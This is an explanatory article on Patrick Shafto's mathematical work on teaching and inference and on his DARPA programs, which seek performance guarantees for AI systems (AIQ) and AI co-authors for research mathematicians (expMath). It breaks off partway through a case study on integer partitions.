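# Patrick Shafto at DARPA: Artificial Intelligence Quantified and Exponentiating Mathematics

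## Shafto's research on teaching and inference, and the move to DARPA

Patrick Shafto is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Shafto studies the mathematics of learning, or how an agent, human or artificial, should draw conclusions from data, especially data chosen by someone else. Shafto earned three degrees at Northeastern University, did postdoctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later held the Henry Rutgers term chair in data science. Shafto also co-founded Redpoll, a startup focused on "human-centered AI", and was its chief scientist from 2019 to 2023, according to DARPA's staff profile, *Patrick Shafto*. For the last two of those years, Shafto was also a member of the mathematics school at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton.

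In September 2023 Shafto joined DARPA, the US defence research agency, as a program manager in its Information Innovation Office. There Shafto created Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, and Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), which funds AI collaborators for research mathematicians. Shafto has also managed In the Moment, which studies when people could entrust hard decisions such as battlefield triage to an algorithm. DARPA still listed Shafto as a program manager in April 2026, but whether Shafto held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

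A program manager is a DARPA official on a fixed term who designs a research program, chooses the teams and judges their progress. Joshua Elliott, who did the job in the same office from 2017 to 2023, described the process in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. The manager pitches an idea to the agency's leadership and receives a budget if they approve it. The manager then publishes a call for proposals (at DARPA, a broad agency announcement) and picks which to fund, with approval from the office's leaders. After that the manager has wide latitude, with a review about once a year. Elliott had spent $10 or 12 million over four years on one language-processing system, then removed it when large language models did the job as well or better. Keromytis (2017), in *DARPA I2O Demystified*, reported launching three programs and managing four others in the two and a half years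 since arriving from Columbia University. Since October 2025 the office's managers have worked under Patrick Lincoln, formerly of the research institute SRI, according to DARPA's profile *Patrick Lincoln*.

Elliott also estimated that nine times out of ten, a new manager ends up running a modified version of the program pitched at interview, or a different program. Shafto's earlier research, which was mostly about teaching, may therefore be a poor guide to what AIQ and expMath became.

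### Teacher and learner

Most theories of learning treat examples as if they turned up at random. A teacher's examples don't turn up at random, and a learner who knows this can get more out of them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, worked out how much more, using two equations that depend on each other. The first describes the teacher, who has a hypothesis $h$ in mind and must choose data $d$ to convey it:

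$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The more strongly some data would lead the learner to believe $h$, the more often the teacher picks them. The number $\alpha$ sets how choosy the teacher is. At zero, the teacher picks blindly among all the examples that fit $h$; as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the very best examples will do. Shafto and colleagues fixed it at 1, so that the teacher chooses in direct proportion to the learner's resulting belief. The second equation describes the learner:

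$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, applied to a learner who assumes the teacher is helpful. The learner uses the chance that such a teacher would have chosen $d$, where an ordinary learner would use the chance of seeing $d$ at random.

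Each equation depends on the solution to the other. The procedure for solving them starts from random sampling, computes the learner's beliefs, puts those into the teacher's equation, puts the result back into the learner's, and repeats until nothing changes. In general there are several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches. The theory does not require people to run this recursion in their heads, only to behave roughly as if they had.

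Shafto and colleagues tested this on 73 undergraduates with a "rectangle game". Some had to convey a rectangle on a board by marking two points, each labelled as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put two inside points at opposite corners and an outside point just beyond the edge. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points fell in the corners and 97% of the outside points in the band nearest the rectangle. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves showed no such preference.

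A less welcome consequence of the same logic is that if a helpful teacher shows everything that matters, whatever the teacher leaves out probably isn't there. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested an early version of the model with 85 preschoolers at a science museum. They built a toy out of plastic pipes with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. An adult showed one group of children the squeaker as a lesson ("I'm going to show you how my toy works"). A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult broke off straight afterwards to attend to something else. A third saw the adult set off the squeak as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then played alone.

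| What the child saw | Children | Average playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full lesson | 25 | 119 s | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 20 | 180 s | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| "Accidental" squeak | 20 | 133 s | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 206 s | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. The adult used the same words, eye contact and demonstration, but an interrupted teacher might have had more to show, so the children had no reason to think the squeak was all there was. They explored about as widely as the children who had seen no demonstration.

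A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested the prediction that children would treat an overheard lesson as if it were meant for them when the pupil knew about as much as they did. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child later found an average of 0.75 of the three other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children taught directly. Children who overheard the adult teaching a parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues could not entirely rule out that children pay less attention when the pupil is their own parent, though the children learned the squeaker equally well either way.

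Later work has narrowed the claim. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that an adult's teaching signals did not restrict preschoolers' later exploration when nobody had demonstrated the toy and the children could discover for themselves how it worked. The model should predict this result, since without a demonstration the children have no omission to interpret.

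### Rows and columns

At Rutgers, Shafto's group turned the two equations into a problem about matrices, which they called cooperative inference. A teacher picks examples to help a learner, and the learner takes that intent into account. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) wrote the possible data as rows and the hypotheses as columns, with a positive entry wherever the data fit the hypothesis. If neither party initially favours any row or column, the learner's equation amounts to dividing each row by its total, and the teacher's to dividing each column by its total. Solving the pair means alternating these steps repeatedly.

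Take the smallest interesting case. Datum $d_1$ fits only hypothesis $h_1$, while $d_2$ fits both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first steps run:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&0\\ \tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots$$

A naive learner who hears $d_2$ can't tell the hypotheses apart and gives $h_2$ a probability of 1/2. But a teacher who means $h_1$ does better with $d_1$ and uses it two-thirds of the time, while a teacher who means $h_2$ can only use $d_2$. A learner who takes this into account raises the probability of $h_2$ to 3/4 after hearing $d_2$. The teacher of $h_1$ then has even more reason to avoid $d_2$, and the next rounds give 5/6 and 7/8. After $k$ rounds the learner's probability is $1 - 1/(2k)$, which approaches certainty but takes 50 rounds to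 reach 99%.

Ordinary speech works the same way. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true when all are red, but listeners take it to mean "not all", because a helpful speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Yang and colleagues scored such exchanges by the average probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher meant. In the example, the score is 2/3 after one round and 1 in the limit. They also proved that, with equal numbers of data and hypotheses and at least one way to pair each hypothesis with its own fitting datum, the score is 1 in the limit exactly when there is only one such pairing. In the example, the only pairing is $d_1$ with $h_1$ and $d_2$ with $h_2$. If $d_1$ fitted $h_2$ just as well, every entry would stay at 1/2 in every round.

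This condition is demanding because the learner must treat some data as impossible under some hypotheses. Statisticians usually assume that measurement error follows a bell curve, which gives every possible error some probability. When Yang and colleagues tried different error distributions in a curve-fitting problem, only a distribution with hard limits allowed perfect transmission at every signal strength.

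### Optimal transport and what happens when beliefs differ

Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Gaspard Monge posed it in 1781 as a question about moving a pile of earth into a new shape. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, showed that teaching fits the same mould, with probability in place of earth. The teacher has to match hypotheses to data, and the cost $C_{ij}$ of using datum $i$ for hypothesis $j$ is high when the learner is unlikely to read it correctly, or when the datum takes effort to produce. The best plan $P$ minimizes

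$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} - \frac{1}{\lambda}H(P)$$

among all plans whose row and column totals match what the two parties believe beforehand. The entropy $H(P)$ measures how spread out the plan is, so a small $\lambda$ favours hedging and a large $\lambda$ favours always using the single best datum. Mathematicians already knew how to solve this problem: take the matrix with entries $e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$ and rescale its rows and columns in turn. At $\lambda = 1$ this is cooperative inference. So the back-and-forth between teacher and learner minimizes a definite quantity, and the existing theorems about transport apply to it. Several models of language, machine teaching and human-robot interaction turn out to be the same procedure stopped after a round or two. In one of the paper's examples, about stating the number of red apples on a table, stopping after one round halves the score, from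 1 to 0.5.

DARPA helped to pay for this work and for Yang and colleagues' paper, years before Shafto joined the agency.

All of this work assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and wants to help, that the learner knows this, and that both start from the same beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and which data fit them. These are strong assumptions, and Shafto's group has done the most to relax the last one. The 2014 model already let teachers choose good examples in proportion to their value, because always choosing the best one can go badly wrong if the teacher has misjudged the learner. Wang and colleagues then proved that the final plan varies continuously with the shared beliefs, so a small enough mismatch does only small damage, though the theorem doesn't specify how small. In simulations with 100 data points and 100 hypotheses, they altered 3% of the entries in one party's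 matrix. As the alterations grew, communication held up better under the full procedure than under its one-round version.

In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) worked out which starting matrices lead to the same limit. One consequence is that a teacher who assumes the learner is naive still arrives at the right plan even if the learner is reasoning about the teacher.

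Robustness fails when the teacher and learner are greedy. As $\lambda$ grows, each plan concentrates on the strongest pairing of data with hypotheses. Wang and colleagues showed that if a slight difference in beliefs gives the teacher and learner different strongest pairings, their plans end up completely mismatched. These results also all assume cooperation, so they don't cover a teacher who is mistaken or wants to mislead. The preschoolers handled one such case when they stopped assuming that squeaking was all the toy did because the adult seemed unfamiliar with it, but the matrix procedure doesn't supply that judgement.

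### Explaining an AI system by teaching

If examples can teach a person a concept, they might also teach a person how an AI system behaves. Yang, Vong and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021) with ResNet-50, a neural network that labels photographs. They used Bayesian teaching to select the few training images most likely to lead a simulated learner to the network's own answer. Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one the network had chosen, correct or not. One group of 66 also saw the selected examples and maps of the parts of each image that had mattered most to the network's decision. A control group of 76 saw only the photograph and the labels.

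Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would give the same answers they would. They predicted 85.26% of its correct answers but only 32.54% of its errors. With explanations, they predicted more of its errors (43.98%) but fewer of its correct answers (78.90%). Their overall accuracy rose from 49.83% to 55.04%, a modest gain on a task where guessing gets 50%.

The overall gain also depends on the test set, in which the network was wrong twice as often as it was right. If the same rates held elsewhere, the explanations would improve people's predictions only for a system that errs more than about 36% of the time. For a more accurate system, they would make predictions slightly worse on average, though a user who cares mainly about catching errors might still want them.

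## Artificial Intelligence Quantified: what it would take to guarantee an AI system's performance

In the Bayesian teaching experiment, people struggled to predict an image classifier's answers, even after seeing well-chosen examples. Shafto thinks professional evaluators are in a similar position. They know how an AI system did on the questions they gave it, but they have "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", Shafto wrote in the abstract of a July 2026 talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*.

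Shafto had made a similar complaint two years earlier, in DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), comparing current evaluations to the quizzes we give people. Someone who gets a quiz question right will usually get it right again when it is reworded, but a chatbot may not. Shafto wants guarantees about how well performance on tested cases generalizes to untested ones, "and math is required for that". Engineers already use mathematics this way to build reliable bridges and jets. AIQ's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can do the same for AI.

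### What DARPA asked for

DARPA described the program in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), its broad agency announcement of 4 June. The agency called existing evaluation methods ad hoc and said they lacked a rigorous theory. In one of its examples, abilities seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew, but later research attributed this to badly chosen scoring metrics. In another, researchers could systematically construct simple prompts that made models leak their training data, a weakness that an ordinary quiz would miss.

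DARPA set out three capability levels, or scales of question:

- At the specific problem level, the question is how a model will do on a case close to the tested ones. If it has solved several versions of an arithmetic problem, will it solve the next version? Evaluators can check a theory by hiding some test results and having the theory predict them from the rest.
- At the level of classes of problems, the question covers a whole region, defined by language ability, type of problem and subject. For example, if a model reasons well and reads medical text well, how well will it reason about medical text?
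- At the natural class level, the question is which kinds of problem suit a model's architecture. DARPA's own example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two language models, would do better at logical reasoning. Ideally an engineer could answer from the design, before anyone trains the model. Optimal transport, which Shafto had applied to teaching, is among the suggested tools.

The work falls into two technical areas. TA1 teams, led by people such as mathematicians and statisticians, prove results about generalization and write software to demonstrate them. TA2 teams test those results at scale. No organization could join both areas, so none tests its own results.

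The program has two 18-month phases. Phase 1 covers specific problems and classes, and phase 2 covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture. DARPA told bidders to budget from January 2025, but SRI did not receive its $1,768,725 contract until 15 May, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). An 18-month phase starting then would run to about November 2026.

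For testing, DARPA named Meta's open Llama models plus at least one of phi-2, ViT, Llava, Kosmos-2 and Stable Diffusion. The list covers text, images and the two combined. Evaluators would also fine-tune these models to "close" them, presumably so that teams faced weights they had not seen. At the specific problem level, predictions had to fall within 5% of the test value.

### What a guarantee can mean

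Strictly, a guarantee is a proved statement that performance stays within given limits whenever stated assumptions hold. Two different kinds of result fit that definition, but the 5% target requires neither.

A sampling bound is the most familiar. Suppose a model's true accuracy on some source of questions is $p$, and an evaluator measures $\hat p$ on $n$ questions drawn independently from that source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a misleading measurement:

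$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 questions, the right-hand side falls to 5% at $\varepsilon \approx 0.043$. So if the model gets 800 right, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its accuracy is between 75.7% and 84.3%. This holds for a model of any size or design, as long as nobody used the test questions to build or select it. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 questions. The bigger problem is that the bound covers only questions from the same source. If the test uses exam questions in English, the bound doesn't cover the model's accuracy on questions in Spanish, or on the same questions as a hurried user would type them.

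A Lipschitz bound can reach untested questions. It limits how fast a score $s$ can change as the input changes:

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $L$ is a constant. If a model scores 0.9 on one problem, another problem lies 0.1 away, and $L$ is 0.5, then its score on the second must be between 0.85 and 0.95. If $L$ is 20, the bound allows a change of 2 in either direction, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. A useful guarantee therefore requires proving that $L$ is small for a sensible distance. That's hard for language, where inserting "not" changes one word and can reverse the right answer.

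Suppose a theory predicts that a model will score 72%, and the model scores 75%. The prediction is off by 3 percentage points, or 4% of the observed score, so it meets the 5% target whether the error is measured in percentage points or relative to the score. But one accurate forecast doesn't prove a limit on the error, and the next could be off by 30 points.

DARPA wanted both proofs and accurate forecasts, and a team could easily produce one without the other. A curve fitted to past results might forecast accurately every time without a theorem to justify it, while a correct theorem might show only that accuracy lies between 40% and 100%.

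### Testing the theorems

The software company Kitware leads testing under a $3.7 million TA2 contract, which it described in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The contract's main product is MAGNET, the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit. A TA1 team fills in an "evaluation card" with its theoretical claim and the conditions under which the claim should hold, and MAGNET runs experiments to test the claim. For the Lipschitz example above, a card would have to state the constant 0.5, how to measure distance between questions, and which models and questions the claim covers. Kitware also plans to generate difficult questions from outside the usual test material.

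The workshop paper *MAGNET*, which Kitware presented in December 2025, described the toolkit as a prototype that would "verify or falsify" claims. Falsifying a claim is easier than verifying it. If a model breaks a correctly proved bound, at least one of the bound's assumptions must be false for that model. If the model stays within the bound, the experiment shows only that there was no counterexample among the cases tested.

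In July 2026 Shafto reviewed the program's first year in a keynote at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Several of the workshop's organizers, including Kitware's Brian Hu, worked on AIQ. In *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), Kitware reported that Shafto had highlighted its work, including the use of AI to translate AIQ's theories into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Such checks can catch mistakes in the reasoning but can't establish that a real model satisfies the assumptions, so the experiments are still necessary. Neither the keynote's abstract nor Kitware's account gives any scores against the 5% target.

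### Forecasting a score from a few answers

A full benchmark can take thousands of answers, and developers constantly produce new variants of models. In the clearest published result of AIQ funding, *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) set out to predict a new model's full score from a handful of its answers and the stored answers of models already tested. DARPA's announcement had cited a personal communication on Lipschitz continuity from Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University.

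The method turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists. It then measures how far apart any two models are in their answers to the same few questions, and uses these distances to place the models on a map, with models that answer alike close together. In the experiments, the map had eight dimensions. Finally, the method predicts the new model's score from its position among models whose scores are known, without having to mark its answers right or wrong.

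The theorem covers the simplest version, which gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbour. If $y$ is the new model's true score and $y^*$ is its neighbour's, then with high probability

$$|y^*-y|\le\gamma(2c+\delta^*)$$

where $\delta^*$ is the distance between the two models on the map, $c$ is the largest error in any model's position, and $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz constant for how fast scores change across the map. Taking made-up values of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the forecast would be within 7 points. With more reference models the nearest one gets closer, and with more responses the positions get more exact. Helm and colleagues conclude that, given enough of both, the forecast can be as accurate as desired and will eventually beat simply marking the few answers.

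This mainly assumes that models near each other on the map have similar scores, and that models resembling the new one are common enough that a large reference set will include some. The first assumption can fail outright when there are very few questions. With a single multiple-choice question, two models that pick the same option sit at exactly the same point even if their full scores are far apart, in which case no value of $\gamma$ works.

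The error $c$ has its own condition, from *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025). The number of responses per question must grow faster than the cube of the number of models, and for 95 models that cube is about 857,000. Helm and colleagues avoid this by using models set to give the same answer every time, so one response per question is enough.

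They tested the method on up to 95 models from the public HELM-Lite leaderboard, excluding the new model's whole family (every Llama variant, for instance) from the reference set. The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale. "Marking" means using the model's score on the few questions as its overall score.

| Task | Guessing the other models' average | Marking 4 answers | Forecast from 4 answers | Marking 64 answers | Forecast from 64 answers |
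| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reasoning | 9.3 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medical exam | 13.1 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

With four answers, the forecast is clearly better than marking. With 64, marking brings the average error below 5 points on every task and beats the forecast in mathematics. So forecasting is most useful when answers are very expensive. Some of the forecast's accuracy comes from knowing how other models did. In legal reasoning, a forecast from one answer is off by 9.0 points on average, hardly better than a forecast that ignores the new model.

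These figures come from a version that fits a straight-line relation between position and score, which did better than the nearest neighbour. The theorem doesn't cover that version, and it leaves $\gamma$ unspecified in any case. The experiments therefore support using the method to forecast scores, but the guarantee remains theoretical.

The method also needs every model to have answered the same questions, which is often unrealistic. In Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. In a follow-up, *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face removed this requirement by comparing answers to similar questions, giving closer questions more weight. Whether AIQ paid for the follow-up is unconfirmed. The researchers proved that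 with enough reference models, the new forecast is at least as accurate as the old one. When no two models share a question, the old method can do no better than guess the average, while the new one does better if the stored answers carry information about the score.

The follow-up can also forecast a model's score on a task from its answers on other tasks, when it has answered no questions from that task. This is close to AIQ's second capability level. The average error was 10.4 points on a suite of 18 tasks and 93 models, and 7.0 points on a suite of 16 tasks and 45 models. A standard method that uses only the table of known scores had average errors of 10.5 and 9.6 points. The theorem here compares one method with another, so it doesn't limit how wrong a forecast can be.

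*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) is about sorting models into categories and was written under the same AIQ award as the original method.

### Objections to performance guarantees

The most basic objection is that deployment differs from testing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that alignment and safety guarantees are "necessarily distribution-relative", so they hold for a particular mix of tasks and may fail for another. Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs that a random sample would almost never contain.

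A guarantee can account for differences between the test questions and real use. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 questions, so that its accuracy on questions from that source is at least 85.7%. If at most 20% of real use comes from elsewhere, and the model might get all of that wrong, its overall accuracy is still at least 0.8 × 85.7%, or about 69%. This is still a guarantee, but a much weaker one, and someone has to justify the 20%. A Lipschitz bound could raise the guaranteed accuracy if the new cases were close to tested ones. The calculation gives no protection against an attacker who can choose any input.

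The bounds may also be true but useless. Classical theory uses performance on the training data to bound performance on new data, and these bounds get looser as the range of models that training could have produced grows. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that for networks with billions of adjustable numbers, the bounds are usually vacuous, meaning no better than a blind guess.

Even recent successes can be slight. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound for GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model. The model's measured error in predicting text was 7.37 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one), the bound was 14.84, and blind guessing would score 15.62. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 165 equally likely tokens, while the bound allowed for about 29,000 out of a vocabulary of 50,000. With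 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound was worse than guessing.

The outlook is better for smaller changes to a model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies language models adapted to judge whether content is safe. Its bounds depend on how short a description of the adaptation can be, so compressing the adaptation tightens them. With heavy compression, the bounds were often tight, even with only 792 samples. With ordinary LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources, they were vacuous in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and error measure, and some 300,000 samples did not help. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by testing a finished model on fresh questions, since the 4.3-point margin doesn't depend on the model's size. But they then can't make claims about questions from other sources, which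 was what Shafto wanted the mathematics for.

The last objection is that the models DARPA named in 2024 are small by today's standards and mostly produce one answer at a time, while AI agents act over many steps. Even for a single answer, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) has bounds that cover the prediction of each next token but not the quality of the finished text. Guarantees for individual steps also weaken over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 37% of 100-step runs have no failures. If the failures aren't independent, a 99% guarantee for each step guarantees nothing about the run, because the failures could be spread so that every run contains one. A 95% guarantee for the run would then need 99.95% at every step, and confirming that for one kind of step would take about 6,000 trials without a failure.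 An agent's early actions also change the situations it faces later, so its steps may not resemble the ones in the test.

Evaluators could treat the whole run as a single question. For tasks from the same source, a thousand independent runs give the same 4.3-point margin however long each run is, but a thousand long runs are expensive. Forecasting from a few runs might cut the cost, and it could also work on closed commercial models because it needs only a system's outputs. But forecasting is weakest for the newest systems. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that a nearest-neighbour forecast can never exceed the best score in the reference set, so it will underrate any model better than all its predecessors.

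## Exponentiating Mathematics: an AI collaborator for research mathematicians

ExpMath aims to develop AI systems that help mathematicians prove theorems on any subject, not only theorems about AI systems, which are the focus of AIQ. DARPA wants an AI "co-author" that can propose useful intermediate results, prove them and explain the proofs to people.

DARPA makes the case for the program in its broad agency announcement, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025). It argues that technology depends on mathematics and that mathematics moves slowly. "Improved understanding, not mere technical correctness, drives mathematics forward", DARPA writes, and understanding comes from abstractions that carry over from one problem to the next. In practice, these abstractions are lemmas, intermediate statements proved on the way to a theorem and ideally reusable elsewhere. (DARPA uses the word broadly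 enough to include definitions.) Mathematicians find lemmas by hand, through experience and much trial and error. Proving them is also slow, and the proofs can have gaps. Andrew Wiles, for example, needed more than a year to repair his first proof of Fermat's last theorem. DARPA hypothesizes that automating both the discovery and the proof of lemmas would speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude.

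A hundredfold speedup would be hard to achieve even if the technology works. Suppose lemmas take up 90% of a mathematician's research time and AI makes that part 100 times faster. Choosing problems, reading and writing up still take as long as before, so the research as a whole goes only about nine times faster. To make it 100 times faster, AI would have to speed up nearly everything, or work on many problems without waiting for people.

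### Breaking a theorem into lemmas

DARPA's term for the first job is decomposition: finding a set of lemmas that together would prove a theorem. Take the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Two lemmas are enough:

1. Every integer above 1 has a prime factor.
2. No prime up to $n$ divides $n!+1$, where $n!$ is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to $n$.

For any $n$, the number $n!+1$ has a prime factor by the first lemma, and that factor is larger than $n$ by the second. So there is always a prime larger than $n$. For example, $n=5$ gives $5!+1=121=11\times 11$, and 11 is larger than 5.

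A mathematician can see that this plan works before proving either lemma. The second lemma has a short proof. A prime up to $n$ is one of the numbers multiplied together in $n!$, so it divides $n!$. If it also divided $n!+1$, it would divide the difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1.

The same theorem can have very different decompositions. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found one that depends on the identity

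$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}\qquad (s>1)$$

As $s$ falls towards 1, the left side grows without limit. If there were only finitely many primes, the right side would stay finite, so there must be infinitely many. This proof is harder than the one using $n!+1$, but Euler's identity turned out to be far more useful. It connects the primes to the function on the left, and the Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where that function, suitably extended, equals zero. An AI co-author that found only tricks like $n!+1$ would prove theorems but give mathematicians little to build on.

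The second job includes formalization, which means translating a lemma into a language such as Lean. The second lemma above could look like this:

```
theorem no_small_factor (n p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p ≤ n) :
    ¬ p ∣ n.factorial + 1
```

In words, if $n$ is a natural number and $p$ is a prime no larger than $n$, then $p$ does not divide $n!+1$. A hurried author might write "no number up to $n$ divides $n!+1$", and most readers would silently make an exception for 1. Lean would reject any proof of that version, because 1 divides everything. Once Lean has accepted a proof of the right version, other people can use the lemma without rechecking the proof. Informalization turns the checked proof back into prose, so that a reader can see why the lemma is true.

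### Removing a lemma from a paper

DARPA suggests testing the system by giving it a research paper with one or more lemmas removed. The system must propose the missing lemmas or equivalent ones, formalize and prove them, and state the proofs in ordinary language. The target is to predict and prove the lemmas correctly in 90% of the evaluation problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student reproducing the solutions by hand. For example, a problem that takes the student 50 hours should take the system 30 minutes.

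The difficulty depends heavily on what the evaluators remove. If they cut only the second lemma from the primes proof, the system would still have the statements that $n!+1$ has a prime factor and that this factor is supposed to exceed $n$, which make the missing lemma almost obvious. The clever step was to consider $n!+1$, and testing whether a system can find that step requires removing much more of the argument. A model may also have been trained on the original paper. DARPA required bidders to plan for including lemmas outside the training data, but some of the textbooks it suggested for the tests have been in print for decades, so recent papers are probably a better source.

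DARPA asked evaluators to cover three fields and attached a famous open problem to each. The Navier–Stokes problem, in partial differential equations, asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in three dimensions. The Riemann hypothesis, in number theory, would give tight bounds on the number of primes up to any size. P versus NP, in computational complexity, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. All three were Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They indicated where evaluators should look for test material, from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers, but the program's targets didn't require anyone to solve them.

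### Thirteen teams

DARPA received 43 bids and chose 13 university-based teams in March 2026, according to HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE054* (2026). UCLA's contract is worth up to $5,046,736 over three years. Its project, ALPHA, covers both decomposition and translation between prose and formal proof, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). Computer scientist Wei Wang leads the team, which includes Fields Medalist Terence Tao. In a statement from UCLA (2026), Tao described the challenge as "automatically decomposing and then formalizing mathematical proofs at scale".

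The University of Maryland and MIT have $2.6 million for a project called GENIUS. Published proofs usually leave out dead ends, so the team wants to record experts' failed attempts and how they break up problems, then train AI systems on these records. The University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* names computer scientist Mohammad Hajiaghayi as the lead researcher.

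New York University's team, led by Claudio Silva and Chinmay Hegde, is working on translation between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use to write papers. Experts can take from a day to several weeks to formalize one page, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

UCI Mathematics (2026) announced a fourth project, at UC Irvine and the University of Southern California, which also has $2.6 million. Its researchers will follow mathematicians working on unsolved problems and measure whether AI helps them make progress. This is closer to DARPA's stated goal than the missing-lemma test. If the other awards, including NYU's, were each between $2.6 million and $5 million, the program would cost roughly $36 million to $61 million over three years.

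The program's kickoff almost certainly took place in March 2026, although DARPA's web page for the program, *Exponentiating Mathematics*, dates it to March 2025. The kickoff was meant to be the first meeting of the funded teams, but DARPA didn't open the competition until 30 April 2025, according to its *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025), and accepted proposals until 15 July. UCLA's contract began on 18 March 2026. More than 130 people attended the kickoff, and five AI companies, including Harmonic and Axiom, gave talks on how their technology could help the teams.

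DARPA planned an evaluation every six months, which would put the first one around September 2026. Neither the program page nor the teams' papers give any scores.

### What the NYU team has built

The most substantial published output so far is Lea, an open-source system for formalizing mathematics. In *Lea* (2026), Patel, Arturi and colleagues describe it as an alternative to provers that take a target and work alone until they finish or fail. A mathematician using Lea can edit a proof, change the plan or redirect the AI agent while it runs. The NYU team connected Lea to Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, so that authors can mark theorems in a draft and have Lea formalize them.

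Their one case study concerns partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum when order doesn't matter. One partition of 8 is 4 + 3 + 1. Drawn as rows of 4, 3 and 1 dots, it has room for a 2-by-2 square in the corner, with some dots left over to the right and some below. Every partition has a largest such square, called its Durfee square, and sorting partitions by its side $s$ gives a formula for $p(n)$, the number of partitions of $n$:

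$$p(0)+p(1)X+p(2)X^2+\cdots=1+\frac{X}{(1-X)^2}+\frac{X^4}{(1-X)^2(1-X^2)^2}+\cdots$$

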